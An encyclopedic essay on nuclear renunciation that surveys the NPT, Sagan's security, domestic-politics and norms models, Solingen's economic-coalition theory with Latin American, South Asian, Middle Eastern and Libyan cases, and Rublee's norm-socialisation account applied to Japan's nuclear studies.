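# Norms, identity and domestic coalitions as explanations of nuclear renunciation, and what they imply for AI restraint

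## Background: states that could have built nuclear weapons and did not

Nuclear renunciation is the decision of a state that could plausibly build nuclear weapons to give up that option. States usually formalize the decision by joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Many governments have made this choice, and political scientists disagree about why.

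Nine states have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They held about 12,187 between them at the start of 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*. The number of states that could build them is much harder to establish, because capability can mean anything from a handful of trained physicists to a working enrichment plant. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan (1996), cited an estimate of about thirty countries with the industry and expertise to build a weapon on a crash basis. A US Air Force college paper with the same title (Curtice 2021) cites a catalogue of 52 countries sorted by nuclear capability. The catalogue's lowest grade is "nil", so 52 is an upper limit on the number that could build a bomb.

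Curtice also counts twenty-four states that have pursued nuclear weapons at some point, ten of which built them. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Not all of the other fourteen stopped voluntarily (war and inspections ended Iraq's programme), but many did, and other capable states never started.

Observers around 1960 expected many more states to acquire nuclear weapons than did. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* recalls a "horror scenario" of more than twenty nuclear-armed states, and credits the treaty with averting it. That may overstate the treaty's effect, because a government that had already lost interest in the bomb could sign and give up little. A long list of members therefore does not by itself show that the treaty changed anyone's mind.

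### What the treaty requires

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify, and all other states can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article II, these members undertake not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them. In return, Article IV confirms their right to civil nuclear energy and to trade in the equipment for it, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

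Article III adds safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nuclear material does not move from civil use into weapons. Each non-nuclear member negotiates an agreement with the agency covering all nuclear material in peaceful activities under its control, wherever they take place. The state reports its inventory and every change to it, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. Safeguards raise the chance that others will notice a diversion in time to react, but they do not prevent one, and the state keeps its reactors and trained staff.

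Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty takes two steps, which can be years apart. By signing, a government accepts the text and, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains, commits itself not to undermine the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. The state is bound by the treaty once it ratifies, which means completing its domestic procedure, often a vote in parliament, and depositing a formal instrument with London, Moscow or Washington. For a state that ratified after 1970, the treaty took effect on the day of deposit, and the state had to begin negotiating safeguards by that day at the latest. A government that has signed but not ratified has declared its intention to join but keeps considerable freedom, because inspectors have no right under the treaty to look at its plants.

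Even ratification is reversible, because Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. Iranian legislators were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported that a deputy, Azizi, had told the Russian state agency that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision from the authorities.

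### Latent capability, and what counts as giving up the bomb

The treaty does not ban latent capability, meaning the materials, plants and skills that would let a state build a weapon fairly soon if it decided to. The hardest part of a bomb to obtain is the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a civil nuclear industry brings a state closer to producing both. SIPRI notes that any state with a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce weapon-usable material. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. The plutonium in typical spent fuel from a power reactor is only 50 to 60 per cent plutonium-239, but it is usable even in a first-generation design once a reprocessing plant has chemically separated it from the fuel. Scholars who measure latency therefore tend to count enrichment and reprocessing plants and pay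 less attention to reactors alone.

Article IV of the NPT protects civil nuclear programmes, so a state can comply fully with the treaty and still move technically closer to the bomb. Sagan argued in 1996 that the lasting problem would be keeping a growing number of latent nuclear states non-nuclear, which would require understanding why governments want the weapon as well as guarding the materials.

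Renunciation is a political decision made by a state with some real capability. It differs from three other conditions in which a state has no nuclear arsenal. In the first, the state lacks the means: with no reactors and few engineers, it has nothing to renounce. In the second, the state has the means but never shows much interest. Canada took part in the Allied bomb project during the Second World War but never began one of its own, so there is no reversal to explain, although its lack of interest may need explaining. In the third, hedging, a government maintains the capability but puts off the decision so that it can go either way later. India after its 1974 test is an extreme example. In the mid-1990s it had the materials and components for a moderate arsenal but was neither testing nor deploying weapons.

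Hedging and renunciation can be hard to tell apart from outside. Ratifying the NPT is decent evidence of renunciation, because it brings in inspectors and makes it harder to change course later. It is not proof, since North Korea joined the treaty and later built weapons. Stronger evidence is that a government closed its weapons research programme and let the specialists disperse, instead of moving them to a nearby civil institute.

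Explanations of why a state renounced nuclear weapons sometimes differ because they date the decision differently. South Africa had six atomic weapons when F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, and he immediately asked for a report on dismantling them. The Berlin Wall fell that November, and South Africa destroyed the weapons and joined the NPT in 1991. If the renunciation is dated to 1991, the end of the Cold War could be the cause. But de Klerk acted before that outcome was clear, so an account that starts in September 1989 will give more attention to the change of leadership, or to the settlements in Angola and Namibia that had already eased the military threat. For states that never built a weapon, the gap tends to fall between other events. Egypt, for example, signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1981 under a different president. The last weapons work, signature and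 ratification can each fall under a different leader with different allies and enemies.

### Sagan's three models

Most of the later debate starts from Sagan's 1996 article, which challenged a near-consensus among American officials and scholars that states seek nuclear weapons only when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet another way. Sagan called this the security model and proposed two rival models, one based on domestic politics and the other on norms.

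The security model comes from realism, the school of international relations which holds that states must protect themselves because no higher authority will. When a rival gets the bomb, a strong state builds its own and a weaker one relies on a nuclear-armed ally. Each new arsenal threatens another state, so proliferation spreads. On this account, the Soviet Union armed in response to the United States, China in response to both, India in response to China, and Pakistan in response to India. States hold back when the threat fades or an ally's promise of protection is good enough. Realists can explain the NPT in the same way. Every state would like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but none can count on that, so each agrees to go without nuclear weapons if its neighbours do too, and inspections give warning if one of them cheats.

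Sagan thought this account was tidy partly because of how scholars put it together. They started from a decision to build and looked back for the threat that "must" have caused it, or from a decision to abstain and looked for the threat that must have receded. They also relied on the explanations of leaders, who have every reason to say that they acted in the national interest. His sharpest counter-example compared France with seven other European states. If France built the bomb because the Soviet Union was dangerous and the American guarantee doubtful, then West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Switzerland, Belgium, Norway and Sweden had similar reasons in the same years, yet none of them built one.

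In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves nuclear scientists who want funds and prestige, military services that want a mission, and politicians who want votes. Foreign threats give these groups a chance to push for it. Sagan's main case was India. China tested a weapon in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, yet India neither began a crash programme nor made a consistent effort to win a security guarantee from a nuclear power. A long bureaucratic fight followed. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed an arsenal, partly because of an estimated cost of $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors. When Indira Gandhi finally approved a test in 1974, her defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the test and her foreign minister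 48 hours before it. Her government was deeply unpopular, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admitted that there is no firm evidence of her motives, but a government acting on a military need would normally have consulted its military.

If domestic interests drive nuclear programmes, a change in who governs should end them. Sagan explained South Africa's case this way. The official reason for a deterrent was the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola, but research had begun in 1971, well before they came. When de Klerk's government ended the programme, it burned the records before telling the public that the programme had existed, which suggested to Sagan that it feared what the African National Congress might inherit. He attributed renunciation in Argentina and Brazil to the arrival of liberalising governments, drawing on Etel Solingen's work on economic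 coalitions.

In the norms model, weapons are partly symbols. Governments of poor countries run national airlines at a loss because a modern state is supposed to have one. Sagan argued that French leaders wanted the bomb in the 1950s for a related reason, as France had lost its standing and was losing its empire. France made the key decisions to start its weapons programme in 1954 and 1955, before the Suez crisis that is usually given as the strategic explanation. By the 1990s the symbolism had changed, and new nuclear states were grouped with North Korea and Iraq. Ukraine had inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union and had an obvious reason to fear Russia. Public support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. Ukraine's parliament still voted to join the NPT in November 1994, and Ukrainian officials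 argued that giving up the weapons was the better way to gain standing.

The norm's effect is harder to isolate in the Ukrainian case than in the French one, because the United States and its allies also threatened economic penalties and paid for dismantlement. Sagan himself called the economic pressure critical. He argued that the norm made the threats believable and the payments respectable, which is plausible but makes the norm's separate contribution almost impossible to measure.

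Sagan accepted that the security model explains the largest number of cases, but argued that different cases have different causes. The later literature has not settled the matter. Curtice treats the three models as pressures that act together, and finds that all ten states that completed a weapon had an immediate or historical security concern. This suggests that a threat is necessary for building a weapon, but few states lack a historical enemy. The finding also cannot explain why other threatened states held back. Farago (2025) defends the older view in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, arguing that politics and norms matter but that security considerations underlie both.

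The 1996 article has a more specific gap for the study of renunciation. Its fullest accounts of domestic politics and norms are about India and France, states that built a bomb or tested one. Its cases of restraint are states that gave up active programmes or actual weapons. The article presents the seven European states that held back as a puzzle for realists, but Sagan never says what stopped them. He acknowledged that there was no developed theory of when coalitions for or against the bomb form and win, or of when a norm constrains a leader, and that little was known about how governments judge their neighbours' nuclear intentions.

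Four explanations now dominate the debate. Solingen argues that governments whose supporters depend on trade and foreign investment give up the bomb because pursuing it would damage the economy that keeps them in power. Maria Rost Rublee argues that many governments have learned from international society to see nuclear weapons as something a respectable state does without. Jacques Hymans argues that most leaders never want the bomb, and that the rare few who do want it because of how they see their nation and its rivals. Realists and scholars of American policy reply that states abstain when they are safe enough without the weapon, or when a great power, usually the United States, protects them or makes them stop.

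## Solingen's argument that outward-looking economic coalitions give up the bomb

Etel Solingen starts from the fact that nuclear policies change while threats often do not. Taiwan and South Korea faced dangerous neighbours for decades, yet in that time both went from exploring a weapon to full membership of the NPT. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa also reversed course. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, Solingen (1994) argued that a roughly constant threat cannot account for these shifts. She proposed that the important change was in who governed and how their supporters made a living. She extended the argument in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), which covers Japan, Taiwan, the two Koreas, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel and Libya.

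### The two coalitions

An outward-looking coalition is a governing alliance of groups that gain from trade, foreign investment and international institutions. Its core members are exporting firms, large banks and industrial groups that can survive without state protection, and people with money they can move abroad. Skilled workers in exporting firms tend to join, as do many managers, scientists and other professionals. The coalition's allies inside the state are the finance ministry and the central bank.

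An inward-looking coalition consists of groups that depend on trade protection, state industry, military spending or nationalist appeals. It includes state companies and their employees, firms that compete with imports, unskilled workers, and politicians who hand out jobs in state enterprises. Armed forces that buy their weapons abroad often belong too, because austerity programmes cut their budgets. In the Middle East and South Asia, militant religious movements have joined such alliances, drawing on popular anger at economic policies that seem to come from foreigners.

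Solingen usually calls the outward-looking coalitions "liberalising", by which she means only their economic policy. A dictatorship can open its economy, as South Korea's did. She rejected the idea that democracy was the real cause of restraint, because elected governments in India and Pakistan had failed to agree on mutual renunciation, while military rulers in Argentina and Brazil had started to cooperate.

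Few governments match either description exactly. In *Mapping Internationalization* (2001), Solingen added a hybrid type that switches between the two strategies, and compared 98 coalitions in 19 states between 1948 and 1993. Outward-looking coalitions traded more, started fewer international crises and avoided weapons of mass destruction. Inward-looking coalitions did the reverse, and hybrids fell between the two without much consistency.

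### From economic interests to nuclear policy

The policy in dispute is usually nuclear ambiguity. A government refuses to open all its nuclear plants to inspectors, or joins the NPT and cheats, so that other states cannot tell whether it means to build a weapon. From the 1970s, a state that stayed ambiguous could lose some of its access to foreign markets, capital and technology. The United States began to penalise such governments with the Symington amendment of 1976, and the main exporters of nuclear technology soon coordinated their own restrictions through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992, for example, Japan held back loans and investment from Pakistan because of its nuclear programme.

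These penalties gave new groups a reason to care about nuclear policy. A firm that wants to import advanced computers starts to care about safeguards when its government's refusal to accept them blocks the purchase. An outward-looking government depends on such firms, so nuclear ambiguity hurts it directly. It also gains more from restraint, which can bring debt relief, export markets and foreign investment to reward its supporters and win new ones. When Argentina, Brazil and South Africa made firm commitments in the early 1990s, exporting states quickly took them off the lists that barred sales of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. An inward-looking government loses much less from the same penalties, because its supporters never relied on foreign markets.

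The other half of the mechanism is domestic. Solingen's lecture slides, *Why have some states opted for nuclear weapons*, describe nuclear programmes as allies of inward-looking coalitions. Such a programme employs a large technical bureaucracy, spends money that parliament does not examine, and gives nationalist politicians real or imaginary achievements to celebrate. It can also be very expensive. Solingen cites an estimate that a weapons programme would have taken three-quarters of the outlay in India's proposed fourth five-year plan. A government that wants to shrink the state and free its budget therefore has reasons to close the nuclear complex even if no foreigner asks it to, including that closure takes money and prestige away from the people most likely to bring that government down.

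This is why Solingen insists that outward-looking coalitions "perceive little inherent benefit in a policy of nuclear ambiguity", and do not simply give up the bomb in exchange for trade. If these governments valued the nuclear option and gave it up for foreign rewards, the rewards would explain the outcome, and her theory would become a detailed account of how sanctions and rewards work. If they saw the programme as a liability, they would want to cut it anyway, and the rewards would be an added benefit.

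The evidence for this part of the argument is mixed. In July 1991, Pakistan under Nawaz Sharif, a prime minister with strong business support and a free-market programme, expressed interest in signing the NPT without India if the United States restored the aid it had cut off. That looks like an offer to give up the bomb in exchange for aid. South Korea is an even harder case for Solingen, because an outward-looking government evidently saw some benefit in the bomb. Park Chung-hee's government considered a nuclear deterrent in 1971, when its economic strategy already relied on exports and foreign loans. It cancelled its early weapons work and ratified the NPT in 1975 after the United States threatened a major break in economic relations.

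Solingen explains why the threat worked. Washington and Moscow pressed many states to stay non-nuclear throughout the Cold War, with very different results. North Korea pursued a weapon despite Chinese and Soviet protection. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her book, Solingen quotes the analyst Joseph Yager's question about Taiwan: why did its leaders "yield so readily to U.S. demands"? She argues that Taiwan's ruling party and Park's government in South Korea had both staked their survival on export-led growth, which a quarrel with the United States would have wrecked. South Korea's economy was growing by more than 10 per cent a year. On this view, the alliance itself was a domestic choice, because a government committed to self-reliance would not have depended on American markets and protection in the first place.

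That explains well why pressure succeeds in some countries and fails in others, but it does not show that Park saw little value in a weapon. The South Korean record supports a more modest version of the theory, in which an outward-looking government may be tempted by the bomb but has too much to lose if it is caught.

Lenders such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) support outward-looking coalitions, but Solingen also warned that harsh loan conditions can turn voters against the governments most willing to give up nuclear weapons. She recommended spreading the benefits of restraint beyond bankers and exporters. She also expected weak reforming governments to exploit this danger by telling creditors that nationalists would take over unless the terms improved. Broad sanctions and military attacks can also backfire, because inward-looking leaders can use them to rally the country.

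### Which states and which decisions the theory covers

The theory covers what Solingen calls fence-sitters, second-tier states that have neither built nuclear weapons openly nor effectively committed themselves to forgo them. *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation* (Solingen 1995) lists India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Libya, Pakistan and North Korea. Iraq is included despite having ratified the NPT because a government that signs and then cheats has not effectively committed itself.

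The five recognised nuclear-weapon states fall outside the theory. Solingen accepts that military competition explains their decisions almost by itself. They also made those decisions in a different world economy. When China developed its bomb, access to foreign capital and technology was not yet conditional on nuclear restraint, so an economic coalition had little to weigh.

For the same reason, *Nuclear Logics* concentrates on choices made after the NPT was in place. This helps the research design because every state in the comparison faced the same treaty, so the treaty's existence cannot by itself explain why some renounced nuclear weapons and others did not. It also limits what the theory can explain, because decisions from the 1950s and 1960s, including most of Sweden's, came before the penalties that are supposed to have discouraged ambiguity.

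A later refinement narrows the prediction further by taking a state's neighbours into account. An outward-looking government has an easier time renouncing nuclear weapons when the states around it are also pursuing trade and want a calm region that attracts investors. Surrounded by inward-looking rivals, the same government faces real threats, and its nationalist opponents can accuse it of surrender. In East Asia, governments in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all tied their survival to exports, whereas most Middle Eastern leaders relied on protected markets and nationalism. Princeton University Press, the publisher of *Nuclear Logics*, describes Egypt as the Middle Eastern anomaly, and Solingen connects Egypt's restraint with Anwar Sadat's economic opening of 1974.

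The second refinement is that giving up finished weapons is harder than giving up a plan to build them. Once an arsenal exists, military planners count on it, many voters are proud of it, and any leader who dismantles it gives up something visible. An outward-looking coalition therefore has its greatest effect if it comes to power before the country has built a weapon. Renunciation is still possible after that point, as South Africa showed by dismantling its arsenal.

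### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil suit the theory well, partly because neither faced threats like those in Korea or the Middle East. Both still kept their nuclear options open for more than two decades, and both changed governing coalitions often enough to allow comparisons within each country.

Argentina's programme began under Juan Perón, who governed in the early 1950s with the support of protected small and medium-sized firms, state companies and the trade unions. He rejected foreign borrowing and membership of the IMF. He also announced that Argentina had mastered nuclear fusion, relying on a false claim by the Austrian physicist who ran the programme. After a coup removed Perón in 1955, the navy took control of nuclear work and kept it for more than 35 years. Reformers tried to rein in the programme, first in the 1960s and again after 1976, when the economy minister, José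 Martínez de Hoz, attacked its cost. But no coalition in favour of free markets held power long enough to succeed, and the navy was still in control after Martínez de Hoz left office.

Brazil's nuclear policy shifted more closely with its governments. Getúlio Vargas, a nationalist who restricted foreign investment, demanded nuclear know-how from the United States in exchange for uranium, and in 1954 the head of his research council tried to buy three enrichment centrifuges from West Germany. João Café Filho, who succeeded Vargas that year and wanted foreign capital, dismissed the council head and gave the United States a two-year monopoly on uranium research and extraction in Brazil. When Vargas's supporters returned to power under Juscelino Kubitschek, a parliamentary commission denounced American influence and called for independent nuclear capabilities.

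The military governments that ruled both countries for much of the 1960s and 1970s had mixed economic policies, keeping many protections for domestic industry but relying more heavily on foreign loans, foreign investment and industrial exports. Their nuclear policy was also mixed. Both governments rejected the NPT as discriminatory and refused to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which makes Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, into effect on their territory. But neither built a weapon or threatened to. In 1980 the two military presidents, Jorge Videla and João Figueiredo, signed the first agreements on nuclear cooperation.

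Those agreements are difficult to reconcile with the view that democracy ended the rivalry. They fit Solingen's account better, but only moderately well, because they involved cooperation rather than renunciation. The elected governments of the mid-1980s then made slow progress on both economic opening and nuclear restraint. José Sarney's government in Brazil fought with the IMF and stopped paying its foreign debt in 1987. Parts of the Brazilian military continued a secret "parallel programme" with weapons applications, even after the drafters of the 1988 constitution tried to put all nuclear work under democratic control.

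The decisive change came when Carlos Menem took office in Argentina and Fernando Collor de Mello in Brazil. Both introduced drastic market reforms. In November 1990 the two countries explicitly renounced nuclear weapons for the first time and agreed to inspect each other's facilities. They approved the detailed procedures in December 1991. Collor closed what observers took to be test sites. Menem put the Argentine programme under a planning director whose main goal was to privatise it, and his government neutralised its most sensitive plants. Both states cut spending, and multibillion-dollar nuclear investments from the 1970s were among the main things they cut. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

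The sequence strongly supports Solingen's theory, but other explanations account for part of it. Both states were close to bankruptcy in the late 1980s, and a government without money may cut a nuclear budget whatever its supporters want. Solingen can reply that earlier austerity had not been enough, since the navy had defended its programme through more than one financial crisis. A harder problem is that Argentina and Brazil changed course together. Each had less to fear once the other did so, and a realist would therefore expect the same outcome. Reciprocity helps to explain why the two governments could safely make an agreement, even if Solingen's theory explains why they wanted one at that moment.

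Brazil's ruling coalition shifted before the process was complete. Collor resigned in 1992 over a corruption scandal, and his successor, Itamar Franco, courted nationalists and the military, criticised international lenders and endorsed statements about Brazil's nuclear sovereignty. The theory implies that this shift should have endangered the agreements. Brazil's lower house hesitated, but it approved the inspections in late 1993 under heavy pressure from the foreign and economic ministries. Solingen reads Brazil's continued refusal of the NPT as a concession to the nationalists. The episode also suggests that officials and signed agreements can sustain restraint through a change of government, which a theory centred on the ruling coalition does not really explain.

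### India, Israel and Libya

In 1994 Solingen wrote that only liberalising coalitions had made effective commitments to give up the nuclear option. Wilfred Wan and Solingen restated this strongly in 2015, writing that no state has renounced nuclear weapons fully and effectively under an inward-looking model. The claim is that outward orientation is necessary for renunciation, not that it is sufficient, so an outward-looking state that keeps the bomb cannot refute it. Such states, most importantly India and Israel, do count against the looser claim that outward-looking coalitions tend towards restraint.

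India began seriously opening its economy in 1991 under P. V. Narasimha Rao, whose government cut subsidies, sought foreign investment and borrowed from the World Bank and the IMF. Rao neither accepted nor completely rejected a Pakistani proposal for a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and he agreed to exchange information on the location of nuclear facilities. Solingen attributed his caution to political weakness, because he led a minority government and the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) was gaining votes. The BJP's platform called for banning foreign loans, investments and imports, and for building and deploying nuclear weapons. A BJP-led coalition government tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

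The tests themselves therefore support Solingen, who had described the party's position four years earlier. Later events fit her argument less well. India kept its arsenal while governments of both main parties went on opening its economy. Pakistan responded to India's tests with its own in the same month, under Nawaz Sharif, a prime minister whose free-market policies Solingen had linked to nuclear moderation. Her two refinements can explain both outcomes, since India already had weapons to give up and Sharif had a neighbour that had just tested. But *Nuclear Logics* came out nine years after the tests, so neither country is independent evidence for the refinements.

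Israel poses a different problem because Solingen made a forecast about it. She saw the Labor Party's coalition, which drew on professionals, high-technology firms and exporters, as more open to arms control than the alliance around Likud, which had closer ties to nationalist and religious voters. There was a precedent in the late 1960s, when Levi Eshkol's government wanted foreign capital for an export-led economy. Historians credit Eshkol with trying to restrain a nuclear programme that had access to unsupervised money. When Labor returned to power in 1992, Solingen expected Israel to become more willing to join a regional agreement and eventually a nuclear-weapon-free zone, but it still has its weapons more than three decades later.

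Solingen's forecast was conditional, because she doubted that Labor could make any nuclear concession before a comprehensive peace and a settlement of the problems with Iran and Iraq. Shimon Peres, then foreign minister, said that Israel would agree to regional denuclearisation the day after such a peace. No such peace came, so the forecast did not strictly fail. But if an outward-looking government will give up the bomb only after its enemies no longer threaten it, the threat explains most of its policy. Israel is probably the case where Solingen's theory adds least to the realist account. The theory helps to explain why Israeli parties differ, but does much less to explain why none of them has disarmed.

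Libya matters most for the strong claim because it did renounce nuclear weapons. In 1994 Solingen placed it among the inward-looking leaderships that had long resisted the nonproliferation regime. Muammar Gaddafi led Libya then and still led it in December 2003, when it announced that it would give up its weapons programme. If his government was still inward-looking, Libya is a counter-example. Solingen argues instead in *Nuclear Logics* that Gaddafi had changed his strategy and was trying to bring Libya back into the world economy.

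Reasonable evidence supports that answer. According to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, the Libyans who argued for ending the programme pointed to the economic recovery they expected once sanctions on the oil industry ended. *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament* reports former foreign minister Abd al-Rahman Shalgam's claim that he warned Gaddafi in 2000 that the programme would cause trouble for the country. If his memory is accurate, the argument inside the leadership began well before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Vice President Dick Cheney later credited with frightening Gaddafi into abandoning the programme.

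Libya fits less well with the idea that outward-looking governments see little benefit in keeping a nuclear option. It sought a security guarantee, which it did not get, and by late 2004 its leaders were frustrated. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* reports that the security assurances and weapons systems they expected had not arrived and that the United States was slow to lift sanctions. Libya can count as outward-looking in 2003, but its leaders' frustration suggests that they gave up the programme in exchange for these benefits.

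### Can anyone identify the coalition before knowing the nuclear outcome?

Libya illustrates the main methodological worry about the theory. Its ruler stayed the same, so a scholar has to decide when his policy turned outward. If the evidence for that turn includes his decision to give up the weapons programme, the theory cannot be proved wrong. Solingen, like Sagan, faults realists for inferring the threat from the outcome, and the same standard should apply to how scholars classify coalitions.

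Her 2001 study did not fully meet it. She sorted domestic groups by their attitudes to economic openness and to international security regimes, including the nonproliferation regime. The typical outward-looking coalition came from groups that favoured both, so part of the finding that such coalitions avoid weapons of mass destruction follows from how she drew the categories. The hybrid type is also a problem because a scholar who already knows the outcome may be tempted to classify a government that doesn't fit the theory as a hybrid.

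A cleaner procedure would use only economic evidence from before the nuclear decision. Tariffs, capital controls, IMF agreements and the backgrounds of economic ministers are all public, and none of them depends on the nuclear program. For Libya, the researcher would have to show a turn in economic policy before December 2003. For South Korea, the procedure would classify Park's government as outward-looking both in 1971, when it considered a bomb, and in 1975, when it gave up the attempt. Statistical researchers have tried something similar with measures of trade openness.

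Solingen's 1994 writing offers a rough test of her argument because it predates the outcomes. She classed North Korea as very close to the pure inward-looking type, and it tested a weapon in 2006. She identified the BJP as the party that would take India nuclear. She also noted that Menem was ready to ratify the NPT by 1995, which Argentina did. Her hopes for Israel under Labor and for the kind of free-market politics that Sharif represented in Pakistan count against the argument. The successes are some evidence for it because they include both inward- and outward-looking governments, although North Korea and the BJP had already made their intentions fairly plain by 1994.

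Solingen claims only a probable relationship, and *Nuclear Logics* sets out four possible futures, two of which would count against her theory. She also allows that outward-looking leaders may miscalculate, play up nationalism to win votes and end up with a bomb they did not originally want. This is realistic, but it gives the theory's defenders an easy way to explain a failure. A better test, which South Korea may yet provide, would be a government with a clearly outward-looking economic policy and no finished weapons that faces a worsening threat and less certain American protection.

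## The argument that states are socialised into not wanting nuclear weapons

Solingen explains nuclear policy by who governs and how their supporters make a living. Scholars of norms think that what governments want can also change, because officials learn from other states what a respectable government does. In this literature, a norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for a particular kind of actor. The nonproliferation norm is that states without nuclear weapons should not acquire them. France could present its first test in 1960 as a national achievement, but a non-nuclear member of the NPT that tested a weapon today would be breaking a promise to nearly every other government.

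### How a norm could change policy

A norm can only affect policy through particular people. A state that joins the NPT needs diplomats to attend the treaty's review conferences every five years, officials to deal with IAEA inspectors, and scientists who work with foreign colleagues under the same rules. Their careers come to depend on their country's good standing, which gives them a reason to object if a minister proposes building a weapon.

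Japan provides two examples, both described in *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (Kishi, 2018). The nuclear chemist Hidetake Kakihana was the main author of a 1968 study of whether Japan could build its own nuclear force, and later became deputy director general of the IAEA. Ryukichi Imai, who spoke to the same study group, later represented Japan at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Their careers show how closely research on a Japanese bomb overlapped with international nuclear diplomacy, but not that either man changed his mind, since the group assumed from the start that Japan would remain non-nuclear.

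A norm can also limit what politicians can defend in public. Rublee (2009), in *The Future of Japanese Nuclear Policy*, describes Peace Depot, a small organisation near Tokyo that graded the government on how well it kept the pledges Japan made at the 2000 NPT review conference. Newspapers ran more than a hundred articles about the group within five years, and a Japanese ambassador told Rublee that such groups constrain the government's ability to assess its nuclear options. A norm can have this effect even if no minister believes in it, because opponents can quote the government's own promises.

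A state's reputation abroad also matters, because it affects how easily other states can organise a punishment. Gibbons (2021) argues that repeated sanctions on Iran rested partly on a shared belief that Iran was behaving inappropriately, as well as on American power. That is plausible, but the effect of the norm is hard to separate from that of the pressure, as it is with Ukraine's disarmament.

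### Rublee's three routes to restraint

Maria Rost Rublee tried to make the argument more precise by drawing on social psychology. In a 2008 article, she divided nuclear restraint into three outcomes that look the same from outside. She applied them to Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany in her book *Nonproliferation Norms*.

Persuasion means that leaders who once wanted the bomb, or at least wanted to keep the option, stop wanting it. In Rublee's account, this usually happens while they are rethinking what makes a state successful, so the norm has to connect with something they already value. The best evidence would be confidential papers in which officials argue that the weapon is not worth having, even if nobody abroad would find out or object. Restraint of this kind should also last if the penalties for breaking the rule become weaker.

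Under social conformity, leaders still want nuclear weapons but hold back because of social penalties and rewards. This requires an audience that can see what the state does and cares enough to react. If this explanation is right, a historian should find that leaders' private statements differ from their public ones and raise concerns about isolation or embarrassment. Restraint should also weaken if the audience loses interest.

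Identification means following the example of an admired or important state, out of desire or habit. It depends on a close relationship with that state, and on that state continuing to favour restraint. If identification explains a government's restraint, its internal papers should refer constantly to what the other state does and thinks, and its policy should change if the other state's attitude does.

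Conformity is the hardest of these mechanisms to separate from rival theories. Japanese officials worried about diplomatic isolation, which is a social penalty, but also about losing imported uranium, which is an economic penalty that Solingen's theory already covers.

### Japan's studies of the nuclear option

Japan is a good place to look for these differences because it had the technology and dangerous neighbours, and it repeatedly commissioned studies on nuclear weapons. But it is also unusual, because the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave its public a reason to hate nuclear weapons long before the NPT existed. Public aversion in Japan is therefore weak evidence that an international norm works elsewhere.

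China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Kishi has found at least 17 reports on nuclear policy that Japan's Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence agency, commissioned between 1963 and 1970. Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, wrote the first important one within seven weeks of the Chinese test, and it was stamped "secret". Wakaizumi saw the logic of a Japanese bomb but rejected it because an arsenal that could survive a Chinese or Soviet attack would cost too much, because the United States and the Japanese public would oppose it, and because it would be bad for nonproliferation. He also advised Japan to keep the latent ability to build a bomb, and to demonstrate its skill with civil reactors and home-built rockets.

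Wakaizumi's argument is mostly calculation, and the norm appears only near the end of a list of reasons that a realist would accept. He was also writing more than three years before the NPT opened for signature, so the treaty cannot have formed his view.

The best-known study came from Kakihana's group of four academics. The first part, from September 1968, found that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs fairly easily, but that a modest nuclear force would cost an average of 61.2 billion yen a year for ten years. The second part, from January 1970, concluded that a nuclear force would not make Japan safer. Half the population lived in the belt of cities along the Tokaido coast, where Japan could not risk even one hydrogen bomb landing. The group also argued that a great power no longer had to have nuclear weapons.

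That last argument is probably the best documentary evidence for persuasion in Rublee's sense, because it concerns what a successful state looks like. It would be stronger if the study had been secret, as Japanese newspapers and many scholars later assumed, but Kishi doubts that it was. One of the four, Michio Royama, put the second part into a book within two months, and the research office printed a version in its journal. Kishi thinks the office wanted to win public support for staying non-nuclear. A study written to persuade the public is weaker evidence of what its sponsors privately believed.

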